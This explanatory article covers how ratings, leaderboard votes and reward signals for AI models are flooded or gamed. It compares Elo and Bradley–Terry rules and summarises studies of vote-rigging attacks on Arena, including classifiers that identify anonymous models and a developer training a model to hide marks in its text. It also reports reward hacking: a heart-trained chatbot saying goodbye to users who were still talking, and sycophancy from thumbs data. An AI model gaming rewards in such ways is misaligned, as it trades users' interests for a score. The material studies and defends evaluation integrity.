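# How ratings, feedback and reward signals for AI systems are flooded and gamed, and which update rules resist it

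## How votes and feedback become scores and rewards

Companies that build AI systems, and people who choose among those systems, rely on very large numbers of small judgments. Visitors to a public website vote on which of two chatbots answered better. Users of a chatbot tap a thumb or a heart under a reply. Paid annotators compare drafts, and automated graders mark them. In each case, a formula combines many of these judgments into one number, the signal, which ranks AI systems or guides their training.

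*Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) points out that a high rank affects which model people use, how much publicity and funding its developer gets and, eventually, revenue. That gives some people a reason to move the signal without building a better model. Flooding means sending many ratings, often from many accounts, to move a signal in a chosen direction. Gaming means raising a signal without raising the quality it should measure, and it doesn't require false ratings. How much either can change a signal depends largely on the update rule, the formula that calculates the signal's new value from a new rating or batch of ratings.

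### From a click to a place on a leaderboard

Arena is a public platform that ranks AI models by votes between two anonymous answers. It opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a project of several universities, and later took the name LMArena, according to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a critical study of the platform. A visitor types any prompt and receives two answers side by side, labelled A and B, from models the platform chooses. The visitor may continue the conversation before voting. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) lists the four voting options as A is better, B is better, tie, and both are bad. The models' names appear after the vote. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes count towards the ranking only if visitors cast them before the names appear, and visitors may vote as often as they like.

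Thousands of verdicts on scattered pairs do not yet make a ranking. Arena obtains one from the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 that gives each competitor one strength score from all pairwise votes at once. If model A has the score a and model B the score b, then

P(A beats B) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b)) = 1 / (1 + exp(b − a)).

The predicted chance that A beats B depends only on the difference between their scores. Adding ten to every score changes no prediction, so *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced the platform, fixes one model's score at zero. Equal scores give each model an even chance, a lead of 1 gives A a 73 percent chance, and a lead of 2 gives it 88 percent. The lead is the natural logarithm of the odds, so if A wins three votes against B for every one it loses, A leads by ln 3, or about 1.1. If B beats C by two to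 one, the formula implies odds of six to one for A over C, even if no visitor ever compared them. This lets a platform rank some 300 models without matching every pair, but it also means that votes between B and C can shift A's standing.

Any set of scores implies a probability for each recorded vote, and the platform chooses the set that makes the whole record most probable. Chiang and colleagues also divide each vote's weight by the probability with which the platform drew that pair, so that frequently shown pairs do not dominate the result. The site previously published Elo scores, from the chess system that moves both players' scores by a limited step after every game. The team switched to Bradley–Terry scores because it found them better suited to statistical estimation.

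Under the policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a new model enters the list once its rating has settled, which takes at least 1,000 votes and usually more. The main text leaderboard is now based on more than five million votes.

### From a click to a reward

The same vote can also help train a model. When a company tests an unreleased model on Arena, Arena gives the company conversation data to help improve it. Arena also publishes some of its voting data. Anyone with records of preferred and rejected answers can use them to train a reward model, which learns from human preferences to score answers. Those scores then serve as the reward in training.

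The developer usually starts from an existing language model and adds a small output layer that produces a single number. Given a prompt x and an answer y, this number is the score r(x, y). The predicted probability that a person prefers one answer to another is then

P(chosen preferred to rejected) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(x, rejected) − r(x, chosen))).

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with answers in place of competitors. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on its InstructGPT models, treats the difference between two rewards as the log odds that a human labeler will prefer one response. The rewards are also fitted on the same principle as Bradley–Terry scores. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on this kind of training, derives the loss, the quantity that training minimises, as the negative logarithm of the probability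 above. The loss for a comparison is 0.69 when both answers have the same score, 0.13 when the chosen answer leads by two points, and 2.13 when the rejected answer leads by two points.

Differentiating that loss shows that one comparison pushes the gap between two scores with a strength equal to one minus the probability that the reward model already gave to the person's choice. That strength is always below one, however perverse the comparison, but the formula doesn't limit how many comparisons one person may send. Unlike a leaderboard, a reward model can also score answers that nobody has judged, so a false comparison may change the scores of answers its sender never saw.

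In the last stage the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers commonly subtract a penalty that grows as the model's behaviour moves away from its starting point, since a model that drifts far can exploit errors in the reward. Preference tuning is the wider term for training a language model to make preferred answers more likely, with or without a separate reward model. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey, show how direct preference optimization manages without one. Write p(y) for the probability that the trained model gives answer y, and p0(y) for the same probability under the starting model. At the optimum of the penalised objective,

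r(x, y) = β log(p(y) / p0(y)) + a term that depends only on the prompt,

where β sets the strength of the penalty. In the difference between two answers to one prompt the last term cancels. The developer can therefore put the logarithms straight into the Bradley–Terry formula and train the language model on the pairs themselves.

A heart or a thumb rates a single answer, so there is no pair to compare. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta trained a classifier to estimate the probability that a reply would receive a heart, and used that estimate as a reward alongside others for helpfulness and safety. Users gave hearts to only about 0.1 percent of messages, but the team made messages with hearts 10 percent of its million training examples, so each heart counted for far more than it would have in the raw traffic. The team described user feedback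 as occasionally adversarial but kept the adversarial examples in the data, and it relied on the safety reward to offset the classifier's bias against proper refusals. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company compares candidate models partly by users' thumbs in small live tests, and that it added the same kind of data as a reward in one April 2025 update.

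### Where the pressure comes from

Outsiders can flood a signal by casting votes or tapping hearts that do not reflect what they think of the answers. They need no access to the company that runs the ranking or the training.

Developers can also influence the ranking, even when every vote is honest, by choosing which models enter it. Arena lets a company test several variants of an unreleased model under anonymous labels and see the results privately before choosing which to release.

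Training can also exploit flaws in a reward signal, even if nobody intends it and no user sends a false rating. It makes whatever earns a high reward more likely, including features that merely accompany good answers. In Meta's data, messages containing the word "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive a heart, because people tend to leave hearts at the end of a pleasant conversation. When Han and colleagues gave the heart reward its largest weight, hearts in a live test rose by 28 percent, but the model's helpfulness score fell by 16 percent. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72 to 2.8 percent, and the model sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to users who had not finished.

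An outsider's ability to manipulate scores depends heavily on how many accounts they control. Security researchers call these accounts Sybil identities when one attacker controls many of them. A limit per account does little if accounts are free, and a check on each rater's behaviour needs enough votes from that rater. Chiang and colleagues proposed a check that measures how unusual each vote from an internet address is compared with earlier votes on the same pair, then combines the results for that address until there is enough evidence. An attacker who spreads votes over many addresses leaves little evidence at any one of them.

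A voter who wants to promote one model also has to know when it is on the screen, and blind voting is partly meant to prevent that. The platform's developers filter out conversations in which a model's or a company's name appears, but the models stay anonymous only as long as nobody can recognise them from their answers. A user who taps a heart inside a company's own chatbot already knows whose model they are rating.

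Attackers can also choose when to vote. A hundred hostile votes make up 9 percent of the total when a model has 1,000 honest votes, but 0.002 percent when it has five million. Under some rules, the timing of votes affects the score even when the totals are the same.

### Two kinds of memory

Some update rules are path-dependent, meaning that the same ratings can produce different results if they arrive in a different order. Elo is path-dependent because each update starts from the scores left by previous votes. The mean, the median and the Bradley–Terry fit give the same result for any order.

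A rule may also be history-sensitive, meaning that it weighs a rater's new input by that rater's earlier record. The mean, the median, the usual form of Elo and the ordinary Bradley–Terry fit all treat new and veteran raters alike.

*am-ELO* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) scores models using a rule that accounts for how reliably each annotator votes and ignores the order of the votes. It multiplies the score difference in the Bradley–Terry formula by an ability value for each annotator, and estimates all abilities and model scores together. Votes from an annotator who tends to agree with the overall ranking affect the scores more. An annotator who votes at random gets an ability near zero, and one who consistently votes against the ranking gets a negative ability, which reverses the effect of their votes. The abilities must sum to one, which assumes that most annotators vote responsibly.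 If most voters were hostile, the fit could treat them as reliable.

A rule can also depend on both the order of votes and the raters' records. For example, it could move a score by a step after every vote, as Elo does, and take a longer step for raters whose past votes had turned out well. An attacker benefits from timing votes when order matters and from controlling established accounts when records matter. Using records can also weaken a flood of new accounts if newcomers start with little weight.

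### A thousand honest ratings and a hundred hostile ones

Suppose 1,000 people rate an answer from 0 to 10, and their honest ratings are spread evenly from 4 to 8. The mean and median are both 6. If 100 hostile raters then each send a zero, the total stays at 6,000 and the mean falls to 6,000 / 1,100, or 5.45. The median falls to 5.8, since the middle of the 1,100 ratings is now 45 percent of the way up the honest ones. Other numbers of zeros give the following values.

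| Hostile zeros | Share of all ratings | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| 1 | 0.1% | 5.99 | 6.00 |
| 100 | 9.1% | 5.45 | 5.80 |
| 500 | 33.3% | 4.00 | 5.00 |
| 1,001 | just over 50% | 3.00 | 0.00 |

Statisticians measure the influence of one rating by adding a very small share of ratings at that value and dividing the change in the result by that share. For the mean, the influence is the added value minus 6, so a zero has an influence of −6. For the median, it is −2 for every value below the middle, because only the side on which the rating falls matters. Multiplying these influences by the hostile share of 9.1 percent gives a drop of 0.55 for the mean, which is exact up to rounding, and 0.18 for the median, close to the true 0.20. Under the definition used in *A method for sparse and robust independent component analysis* (2025), a rule has bounded influence if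 no single contamination at any point can move its result by an unlimited amount. The median meets this condition on any scale, while the mean meets it here only because the form limits ratings to between 0 and 10.

A rule's breakdown point is the statistical term for the share of hostile raters it can survive. *On (in)consistency of M-estimators under contamination* (2025) gives the version that David Donoho and Peter Huber proposed in 1983, which is the smallest share of arbitrary values that, when added to good observations, can move the result without limit. For the mean of 1,000 ratings on an unlimited scale, one added value is enough. The median stays bounded until the added values make up half of the total.

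No result can go to infinity on a scale from 0 to 10, so *Robust machine learning by median-of-means* (2017) allows an adapted definition for bounded quantities. One reasonable choice is to ask when hostile raters can push the score below every honest rating. With 1,000 honest ratings, the mean falls to the lowest of them once 500 zeros are added, a third of all ratings. The median stays within the honest range until the zeros equal the honest ratings in number. One more zero drops it to 0, well below the mean. The median's small losses before that point also depend on honest ratings being evenly spread. If they are split between very low and very high, a few added votes can move the median from one group to the other.

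## Elo and Bradley–Terry: when the order of votes matters

Chiang and colleagues published Arena's first Elo table in May 2023, after about a week of voting, with the open model Vicuna-13B on top at 1,169 points. On 7 December 2023, when the site had more than 130,000 votes on over 40 models, they announced a move to a Bradley–Terry fit. Both methods use the same formula for the chance that one model beats another, and they ranked Arena's models almost identically. But they respond very differently to a flood of hostile votes, because an Elo score, unlike a Bradley–Terry score, depends on when those votes arrive.

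### How one vote moves an Elo rating

Suppose models A and B have the ratings R_A and R_B. Boubdir, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Elo Uncovered*, give the predicted chance that A wins as

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

A lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. This is the Bradley–Terry formula on a different scale, where one unit of the earlier score equals 400/ln 10, or 173.7 Elo points. After the vote, the rule changes A's rating to

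R_A + K(S − E),

where S is 1 if A won and 0 if it lost. B loses as many points as A gains. The step size K is the ceiling on what one vote can do to one rating, and the surprise, S − E, decides how much of K the vote uses. Arena's own notebook set K to 4, as bryanyzhu (2024), in *Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system*, shows. At that setting a win between equal models adds 2 points to the winner and takes 2 from the loser. A favourite with a 400-point lead gains only 0.36 points by winning but drops 3.64 by losing.

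Chess needs a rule of this kind because players improve and decline, so recent games should count for more. The rule also lets clubs around the world update ratings without a central record of every game. Boubdir and colleagues give 32 as the usual K for novices and 16 for experienced players, since a beginner's strength changes faster.

### Why Arena changed the rule

Chiang and colleagues noticed that the running Elo scores varied considerably, and tried to find a K small enough to keep scores stable but large enough to let a new model climb quickly. They settled on shuffling the whole record of votes 1,000 times, running Elo through each order and combining the results. This produced stable scores, but the spread across the shuffled runs made the confidence intervals too wide.

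Arena also differs from chess in that it holds the full history of votes in one place and most models don't change between votes, so it doesn't need to update ratings after each vote. If every model has a fixed strength, the Bradley–Terry fit is the maximum-likelihood estimate of the strengths that Elo tries to track. The team counted a tie as half a win and half a loss. As expected, after the switch, models with few votes had wider intervals than models with many.

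GPT-4 was an early test of the assumption that a model's strength is fixed. On 27 June 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 interface switched automatically from the March version of the model to the June version, and Arena pooled the votes for both. When Chiang and colleagues separated the votes, the March version scored 1,201 and the June version 1,152. They thought visitors might have preferred the March version, but Arena's users could also have changed over the summer, and the March version had never faced the newer competitors. They put it back online, and it was still doing well after 1,000 new votes.

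### One flood under both rules

If two equally good models, A and B, split 1,000 honest votes evenly and 100 hostile votes all go to A, the totals are 600 to 500. The Bradley–Terry fit depends only on these totals, so it puts A ahead by 400 × log10(600/500), or about 32 points, wherever in the sequence the hostile votes fall.

For Elo, let x be A's lead. A vote for A raises A's rating by K(1 − E) and lowers B's by the same amount, so the lead grows by

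2K(1 − E) = 2K / (1 + 10^(x/400)).

If n counts the hostile votes and we treat it as continuous, this expression is the slope dx/dn. Multiplying both sides by 1 + 10^(x/400) and integrating from a lead of zero gives

x + 173.7 (10^(x/400) − 1) = 2Kn.

With K = 4 and n = 100, the right side is 800 and the solution is x = 248. Adding the votes one at a time, without the continuous approximation, gives 249. So if the flood comes last, the expected gap is nearly eight times the Bradley–Terry gap from the same votes.

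If honest votes then follow, half of them go to each model, so the average vote changes A's lead, x, by 2K(1/2 − E), which is negative as long as A is ahead. Integrating again shows that sinh(x/347), the hyperbolic sine, shrinks tenfold for every 800/K honest votes. When the lead is small, it shrinks at practically the same rate. At K = 4, the 248-point lead halves after about 66 honest votes and drops below the Bradley–Terry figure after about 186. When all 1,000 honest votes come after the flood, the expected lead is 0.003 points. The next table repeats the calculation for larger floods, always with 1,000 honest votes in total.

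| Hostile votes | Bradley–Terry, any order | Elo, flood last | Elo, 200 honest votes after flood | Elo, flood first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 32 | 248 | 27 | under 0.1 |
| 200 | 58 | 364 | 43 | under 0.1 |
| 500 | 120 | 529 | 75 | under 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 191 | 655 | 110 | under 0.1 |

Under Elo, each vote in a sustained flood has less effect than the one before, because each win makes the next more expected. The first hostile vote widens the gap by 4 points, the hundredth by about one and a half, and the thousandth by less than a fifth of a point. Once the lead is large, the term 10^(x/400) dominates the equation, and ten times as many votes add only about 400 points, though the gap has no upper limit. In a large flood, the Bradley–Terry gap also grows with the logarithm of the number of votes, but from a much lower starting point.

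The main difference between the two rules is that earlier honest votes dilute an attack under Bradley–Terry but not under Elo. Under Bradley–Terry, an attacker who needs 100 votes to open a 32-point gap against 1,000 honest votes needs 1,000 to do so against 10,000. Fleisig and colleagues simulated attacks on real Arena data and found that the number of manipulated votes needed grew roughly in proportion to the size of the dataset. Under Elo, 100 hostile votes at the end open a gap of about 248 points whether 1,000 or a million honest votes came before them.

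Under Elo, A's expected lead stays constant only when A's predicted chance of winning equals the share of votes A receives. For a 248-point lead that share is 81 percent, so if honest visitors remain evenly split, the attacker must keep supplying about 61 percent of all new votes to maintain the lead. An attacker who supplies one vote in eleven can sustain a lead of 32 points, exactly as under Bradley–Terry. Arena's shuffling had much the same effect because it spread a flood of votes evenly through the record.

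Path-dependent rules that weight recent votes more heavily, such as Elo, therefore protect a ranking from old floods of votes but expose it to recent ones. An attacker who wants a high rank just for the day of a product launch would prefer Elo, while one who wants a lasting advantage from a single burst of votes would prefer Bradley–Terry. Other path-dependent rules instead keep an early result in place, as Community Notes on the social network X sometimes does.

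The example has only two models, which makes Elo look somewhat worse than it would on a full leaderboard. If the hostile votes for A were spread over many equal opponents, each opponent's rating would barely move, and A would lead them by about 153 points instead of 248. But only honest votes involving A would correct its rating, and those arrive more slowly on a site with hundreds of models.

### What K trades off

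A smaller K weakens the effect of a recent flood but prolongs the effect of an old one. It also reduces how much scores drift at random under honest voting. Between two equal models, each vote moves the gap up or down by about K points, while the formula pulls the gap back toward zero in proportion to its size. These effects balance when the gap's standard deviation is roughly the square root of 173.7K. The figures below come from this approximation and the equations above.

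| K | Lead after 100 hostile votes | Honest votes that shrink a small lead tenfold | Random gap between equal models (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87 | 800 | 13 |
| 4 | 248 | 200 | 26 |
| 16 | 488 | 50 | 53 |
| 32 | 614 | 25 | 75 |

At K = 4, the Elo scores of two equal models typically differ by about 26 points, even without an attacker, and more votes don't reduce this typical gap. A Bradley–Terry fit to 1,000 honest votes has a standard error of about 11 points, which keeps falling as votes accumulate. An Elo score at K = 4 is about as precise as a Bradley–Terry fit to the last 170 votes.

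Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil, in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*, describe the same trade-off in machine-learning terms. They write the running score as logistic regression updated after each vote, with a learning rate in place of K. This score adapts when the voters or the models change, but it never converges. The fit to the whole record converges to the true strengths if fixed true strengths exist, but doesn't adapt if they change.

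Arena has kept the Bradley–Terry fit. The open-source package that LMArena released for its leaderboards implements it, and in May 2026 the platform added terms to correct for two biases, one of them a tendency to favour the answer on the left, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*. Arena removes old votes by hand when they should no longer count. In July 2026, for example, it recalculated the scores of Claude Fable 5 on four leaderboards using only votes from 1 July onwards. Its policy is also to mark the score of a model tested before release as preliminary until enough fresh votes have come in, and to take a model off the list for re-evaluation if the public version differs from the one visitors tested. These measures provide some of the benefit of a larger K without making every score depend on the last few hundred votes, but they require somebody to notice that a model has changed.

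### How much order matters in practice

Boubdir and colleagues measured the effect of vote order without any attacker. They simulated 1,000 votes between two models, with one model's chance of winning set at 51, 55 or 60 percent, and ran Elo through the votes from equal starting ratings. Then they reshuffled the same votes and ran Elo again, so any difference in the final scores came from order alone. They compared the scores from a single order with averages over as many as 10,000 orders, and in a further test tried K values from 1 to 64.

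The ratings were stable when model A won at least 60 percent of the time. Near 50 percent, the two models' ratings crossed repeatedly within a single ordering of the votes, and the weaker model could finish ahead, more often at high K. This happened because a 51 percent win rate corresponds to a true gap of only 7 points, far less than the 53-point gap that K = 16 produces by chance between equal models. At 60 percent, the true gap is 70 points. Averaging over at least 100 orderings largely removed this instability.

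Close contests, however, are hard for every rule. If A's true chance of winning is 51 percent, B will still get more votes than A in about a quarter of all samples of 1,000, and Bradley–Terry will then rank B first. Its advantage is that the same votes give the same answer in any order, with an interval that shows how uncertain that answer is.

A small K caused a separate problem when Boubdir and colleagues added a third model. In one simulation, A beat B 75 percent of the time, B beat C 51 percent of the time, and A never met C. With K = 1, the average over 100 orders wrongly put C (1,361 points) above B (1,343). With K = 16, B came out slightly ahead. This is probably because B's losses to A lowered its rating directly, while C's rating could follow only through its contests with B, and steps of at most one point were too small for it to catch up. Averaging over shuffled orders can't fix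 this, because C's rating falls too slowly in nearly every order.

The team then used human judgments of answers to 400 prompts. Flan-T5-XXL had beaten the smaller Flan-T5-XL by 64 percent to 36, and it stayed ahead for every K and every number of vote orders tested. Two versions of the Dolly model had split the votes 51 to 49, and their ranking was volatile in a single order but steadier when the team averaged 100 orders at a fairly small K. The team recommends using at least 100 orders, with a small K for close contests and a larger one where one model is clearly better. They excluded ties from both the simulations and the human data.

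### When voters can see earlier votes

All of this arithmetic assumes that the flood didn't change the honest votes. If people can see how others voted, the flood may change how they vote, and the order of votes then affects the result even under a rule that ignores order.

Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor tested this on a news website where readers vote comments up or down. Their experiment, published in *Science* in August 2013, ran for five months and covered 101,281 comments. They gave randomly chosen comments an artificial up-vote or down-vote and left others unchanged as controls. Random assignment was essential because a high-scoring comment may simply be a good one. MIT News reported that an artificial up-vote made the next person to see the comment 32 percent more likely to vote it up, compared with the control group. By the end, the up-voted comments had an average rating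 25 percent higher than the controls and were 30 percent more likely to reach a very high score.

Later honest votes thus did not cancel the effect of one false vote at the start. A forum post titled *Meta* quotes the paper's explanation that readers downvoted the promoted comments no more often than the others, so the advantage accumulated. The website did not sort comments by popularity, so the promoted comments did not gain votes by moving up the page. On a site that sorts by score, the effect could be larger.

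After false down-votes, some readers down-voted too, but others responded with up-votes, and in the long run the two reactions cancelled out. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, adds that the team found little sign that the artificial votes had attracted a different kind of voter. The proportion of up-votes changed within groups of the same users, which suggests that their opinions changed. The effect appeared for politics, business, and culture and society, but not for economics, information technology, general news or humour.

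An experiment on Reddit gave partly contrary results. Maria Glenski and Tim Weninger used a program that picked the newest post every two minutes and randomly voted it up, voted it down or left it alone. According to Pacific Standard's *The Impressive Power of an Upvote on Reddit*, the sample was 93,019 posts between September 2013 and January 2014, with final scores read four days later. *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (2016) reports that an up-vote raised the final score of posts by 11 percent on average but had no comparable effect on comments. Down-votes lowered the final scores of posts by 5 percent and of comments by 37 percent. Readers' tendency to correct an unfair down-vote may therefore be specific to one website. Both experiments show that a single early vote can still affect the total long afterwards.

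This kind of imitation undoes some of Elo's protection against old floods, because Elo and Bradley–Terry both count imitative votes the same as independent ones. Suppose seeing A's early lead moves later honest voters from an even split to 52 percent for A. If 100 hostile votes come first and 1,000 of these honest votes follow, Elo's expected gap settles at 14 points instead of zero and stays there for as long as the voters lean that way. The Bradley–Terry gap is 44 points instead of 32.

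Arena's blind voting keeps a model's rank from directly swaying voters, because they don't know which model wrote each answer. A rating form that shows the current score beside the item lacks this protection.

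## Vote rigging on Chatbot Arena

Blind voting protects a ranking only while voters can't tell which model wrote which answer. Some people may try to find out because a high rank is valuable. Companies use their positions on Arena to market their models, according to The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns*.

Arena has also become a business, and some of its customers are companies whose models it ranks. In January 2026, it raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.7 billion. In the announcement, LMArena (2026) listed OpenAI, Google and xAI among the companies it works with and reported annualized revenue of more than $30 million from paid evaluations, which it had begun selling in September 2025. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that this figure had reached $100 million by June. In October, Arena raised another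 $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion (*AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B*, 2026). Arena can sell evaluations only if people trust its votes, so it has a financial reason to keep false ones out.

Two research groups warned Arena in August and September 2024 that outsiders could rig the ranking. Both published their attacks in January 2025.

### Recognising a model and voting for it

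*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (Huang, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-step attack in which the attacker works out which model wrote an answer, then votes for or against that model. Some of Arena's developers worked on the study.

When asked who it was, each of the models the team lists revealed its name or its maker in more than 90 percent of its answers. But most models gave only a family name such as Llama, which doesn't identify the version, and Arena discards votes on conversations that reveal a name.

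The team therefore collected answers from 22 models to the same prompts and trained simple classifiers to tell one model's answers from the rest. Using answer length alone, the classifiers were right roughly 70 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Counting how often each word appeared raised accuracy to between 92 and 96 percent on ordinary English prompts, and to more than 95 percent on the prompts that separated the models best. A developer promoting its own model can identify its answers more easily, by recording everything the model writes or training it to leave a hidden mark in its text.

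These tests used equal numbers of answers from the target model and from other models. On Arena, any one model is much rarer. If the platform draws pairs evenly from 129 models, the target appears in about 155 of every 10,000 pairs. A classifier that misclassifies 5 percent of pairs would detect the target in 147 of them but also raise about 490 false alarms. The attacker would cast more than three misdirected votes for every intended one. Those votes would mostly help random models, so they would do little for the target and make the attacker easier to notice.

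To estimate how many votes an attacker needs, the team used a simulation platform from Arena and 1.67 million recorded votes by about 477,000 users. They assumed 95 percent accuracy, added the attacker's votes and refitted the Bradley–Terry scores after every 1,000 battles. A battle is one pair of answers shown, whether or not the attacker votes on it.

| Target model | Change in rank | Votes already recorded | Attacker's votes | Battles needed |
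|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (experimental) | 2nd to 1st | 20,071 | 696 | 45,000 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 3rd to 2nd | 77,509 | 903 | 60,000 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 3rd to 4th | 77,509 | 3,125 | 196,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5th to 1st | 47,703 | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| LLaMA-13B | 129th to 125th | 2,443 | 381 | 24,000 |

Near the top of the list, most one-place moves took fewer than 1,000 votes. Low-ranked models needed on average only 30 percent as many votes as high-ranked ones to climb a few places, mainly because they started with fewer votes. If a model has n votes and wins half of them, one extra win raises its log-odds by about 2/n, or 347/n points on Arena's scale. By this estimate, a single vote adds 0.14 points to a model with 2,443 votes and 0.004 points to one with 77,509.

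The attacker's votes in the table come to about 1.5 percent of the battles, close to the share in which the target would appear. The totals therefore seem to leave out votes cast when the attacker mistakes another model for the target, and a real attacker might cast several times as many votes.

### Votes between other models

Chatbot Arena had more than 190 models when Min, Pang and colleagues studied vote rigging there. A given model appeared in only about 1 percent of battles, so an attacker who voted only for the target model would waste the other 99 percent. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang et al., 2025) points out that votes in those other battles can also change the target's ranking, because the Bradley–Terry fit estimates all the models' scores together.

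For example, suppose models T, R and C have equal scores because each pair has split 1,000 honest votes evenly. An attacker who wants T to finish above R adds 100 votes for C over R. Refitting the scores puts T about 11 points ahead of R without any new votes on T, because R has lost more often to C and T's even record against C now counts for more. If T and R had never met, the lead would be 32 points, the same as from adding 100 votes for T over R to 1,000 evenly split votes between those two models alone.

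The same votes put C 11 points ahead of T, so careless voting can replace one rival with another. Min and colleagues' attacker chooses the vote that most improves the target's score relative to the model one place above it. The attacker can calculate each vote's effect exactly with the full voting record, or approximate it with a single Elo step if only the public scores are available.

The strategy requires the attacker to recognise every model, which is harder than recognising one. The team trained a classifier on 25 models, and its top prediction was right about 79 percent of the time. They also tested it on answers they obtained from three models through Arena, and it correctly identified between 22 and 30 of every 30. They cast no false votes on the site.

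Min and colleagues simulated the attack on about 1.7 million past votes covering 129 models. They state that hundreds of new votes can improve a model's rank, but their main tests added 20,000. Under ideal conditions, where the attacker knew every model's identity, these votes raised the target model by about ten places on average, compared with four when the attacker voted only in battles that included it.

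The advantage was greatest when the target rarely appeared. Even when the target appeared in none of the attacker's battles, it rose five or six places. When the attacker couldn't identify the models in half of the battles, the gain fell to between four and six places. Adding 100,000 votes from other users at the same time reduced the gain by only about one place. In a more realistic test with 25 models and the imperfect classifier, the target rose by an average of five places when the attacker had the full voting record and three when the attacker had only the public scores.

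### How far a model can climb

Fleisig and colleagues trace this weakness to the Borda count, an election rule in which voters rank all the candidates and each candidate earns a point for every candidate ranked below it. Earlier work found that a Bradley–Terry fit implicitly ranks by the same criterion, the average chance of being preferred to the other candidates. Under the Borda count, supporters of one candidate can hurt its main rival by ranking an outsider above that rival, even if they think the outsider is worse. On a leaderboard, votes for C over R hurt R in the same way.

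Researchers tested vote rigging on about 100,000 Arena votes covering 55 models, adding up to 10,000 false votes for each target model. When the attacker calculated the best vote in every battle, models rose by up to 20 places, with 23 climbing more than ten places and eight reaching the top five. A simpler strategy that skipped the calculation raised models by up to 15 places, but it brought 15 models into the top five.

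Raising a model two or three places usually took fewer than 2,000 votes. A model climbed most easily when many others had slightly higher scores, because a small increase moved it past several of them. The number of models up to 50 points above the target was the strongest predictor of its gain. Together with the other factors the team measured, this count explained about two-thirds of the variation between models.

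The three studies' results are closer than their headline figures suggest, because the studies count votes differently. Huang, Nasr and colleagues count only votes in battles that include the target, while the other two teams count every battle in which the attacker votes. Counting every battle, moving Gemini from second to first took 45,000 votes, or 2.7 percent of the votes on record. Min and colleagues' 20,000 votes were about 1.3 percent of the votes they started with, and gained more places because their targets were mostly in the crowded middle and lower parts of the list. The small gains in Fleisig and colleagues' tests took up to 2 percent.

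Fleisig and colleagues varied the total number of votes and found that the number an attacker needs grows in proportion to it. If this holds for Arena's live text leaderboard, which has five million votes, the same shares would come to between 65,000 and 135,000 votes. The code and search leaderboards have only about 100,000 votes each, roughly the number in the simulation.

But those five million votes don't protect every model equally. Fleisig and colleagues increased every model's votes together when they enlarged the record, whereas on the live site a new model can join the list with as few as 1,000. If a model has 3,000 votes and wins half its battles, 100 extra wins raise its score by about 11 points, however many votes the older models have. Attackers also meet new models more often, because Arena tends to show a model more just after its release. A new model is therefore probably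 the easiest target, and this is when its developer most wants a good rank.

None of the teams tried to move the live ranking, so nobody has shown that an attack would get past Arena's defences. Fleisig and colleagues also assume in their main results that the attacker knows which models are on the screen. They tested identification separately, with a quarter of the answers coming from the target model. For most models with publicly available weights, more than 80 percent of the answers they attributed to the target were really its own, but for three OpenAI models only 40 to 50 percent were. Arena told Huang, Nasr and colleagues that it knew of no attempts to rig the leaderboard, which is some reassurance, although it could have failed to notice attacks.

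### When two votes decide first place

A ranking can also depend on a handful of votes without any rigging. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) found two votes, out of 57,477, whose removal changed first place on Arena. Both were losses by second-placed GPT-4-1106-preview to much weaker models, Vicuna-13B (43rd) and StripedHyena-Nous-7B (45th). Without those losses, it overtook GPT-4-0125-preview.

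There are about 1.65 billion ways to choose two votes from that record, so the team couldn't refit the ranking for every pair. They used a linear approximation to estimate how much each vote contributed to the gap between two models, removed the votes that contributed most, and then refitted the scores exactly. Because of this exact refit, every change of rank they report is real, though the approximation can miss others. The method takes less than three minutes on a laptop for about 50,000 votes.

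Upsets matter most because surprising votes move a Bradley–Terry score further, as in Elo. Even so, two losses to opponents it had a 90 percent chance of beating would lower the score of a model with several thousand votes by less than one point. Two such losses decided first place because the top two models were almost level.

This kind of fragility isn't evidence of manipulation. The team searched the finished record for the most damaging votes, whereas an attacker can't delete honest votes and can only add new ones, in battles that the platform chooses and without knowing how other visitors will vote. Removing two votes at random would almost never change the leader. Nothing in the record shows that the two upsets were dishonest. A language model used as a judge rated both verdicts as unusual, but some visitors have unusual tastes. The Decoder quotes Tamara Broderick, the study's senior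 author, as saying that perhaps the voters "mis-clicked or weren't paying attention".

With the same method applied to NBA results, removing 17 of 109,892 games changed the top team. This shows that the best teams were very close, not that any games were fixed.

Rigging does take fewer votes, however, when the race is close. An attacker couldn't remove GPT-4-1106-preview's two upsets, but about four extra wins over equally strong models would have roughly cancelled them. Random votes can also distort the rankings. Huang, Shen and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhao and colleagues in which replacing 10 percent of the votes with coin flips moved two models by up to five places.

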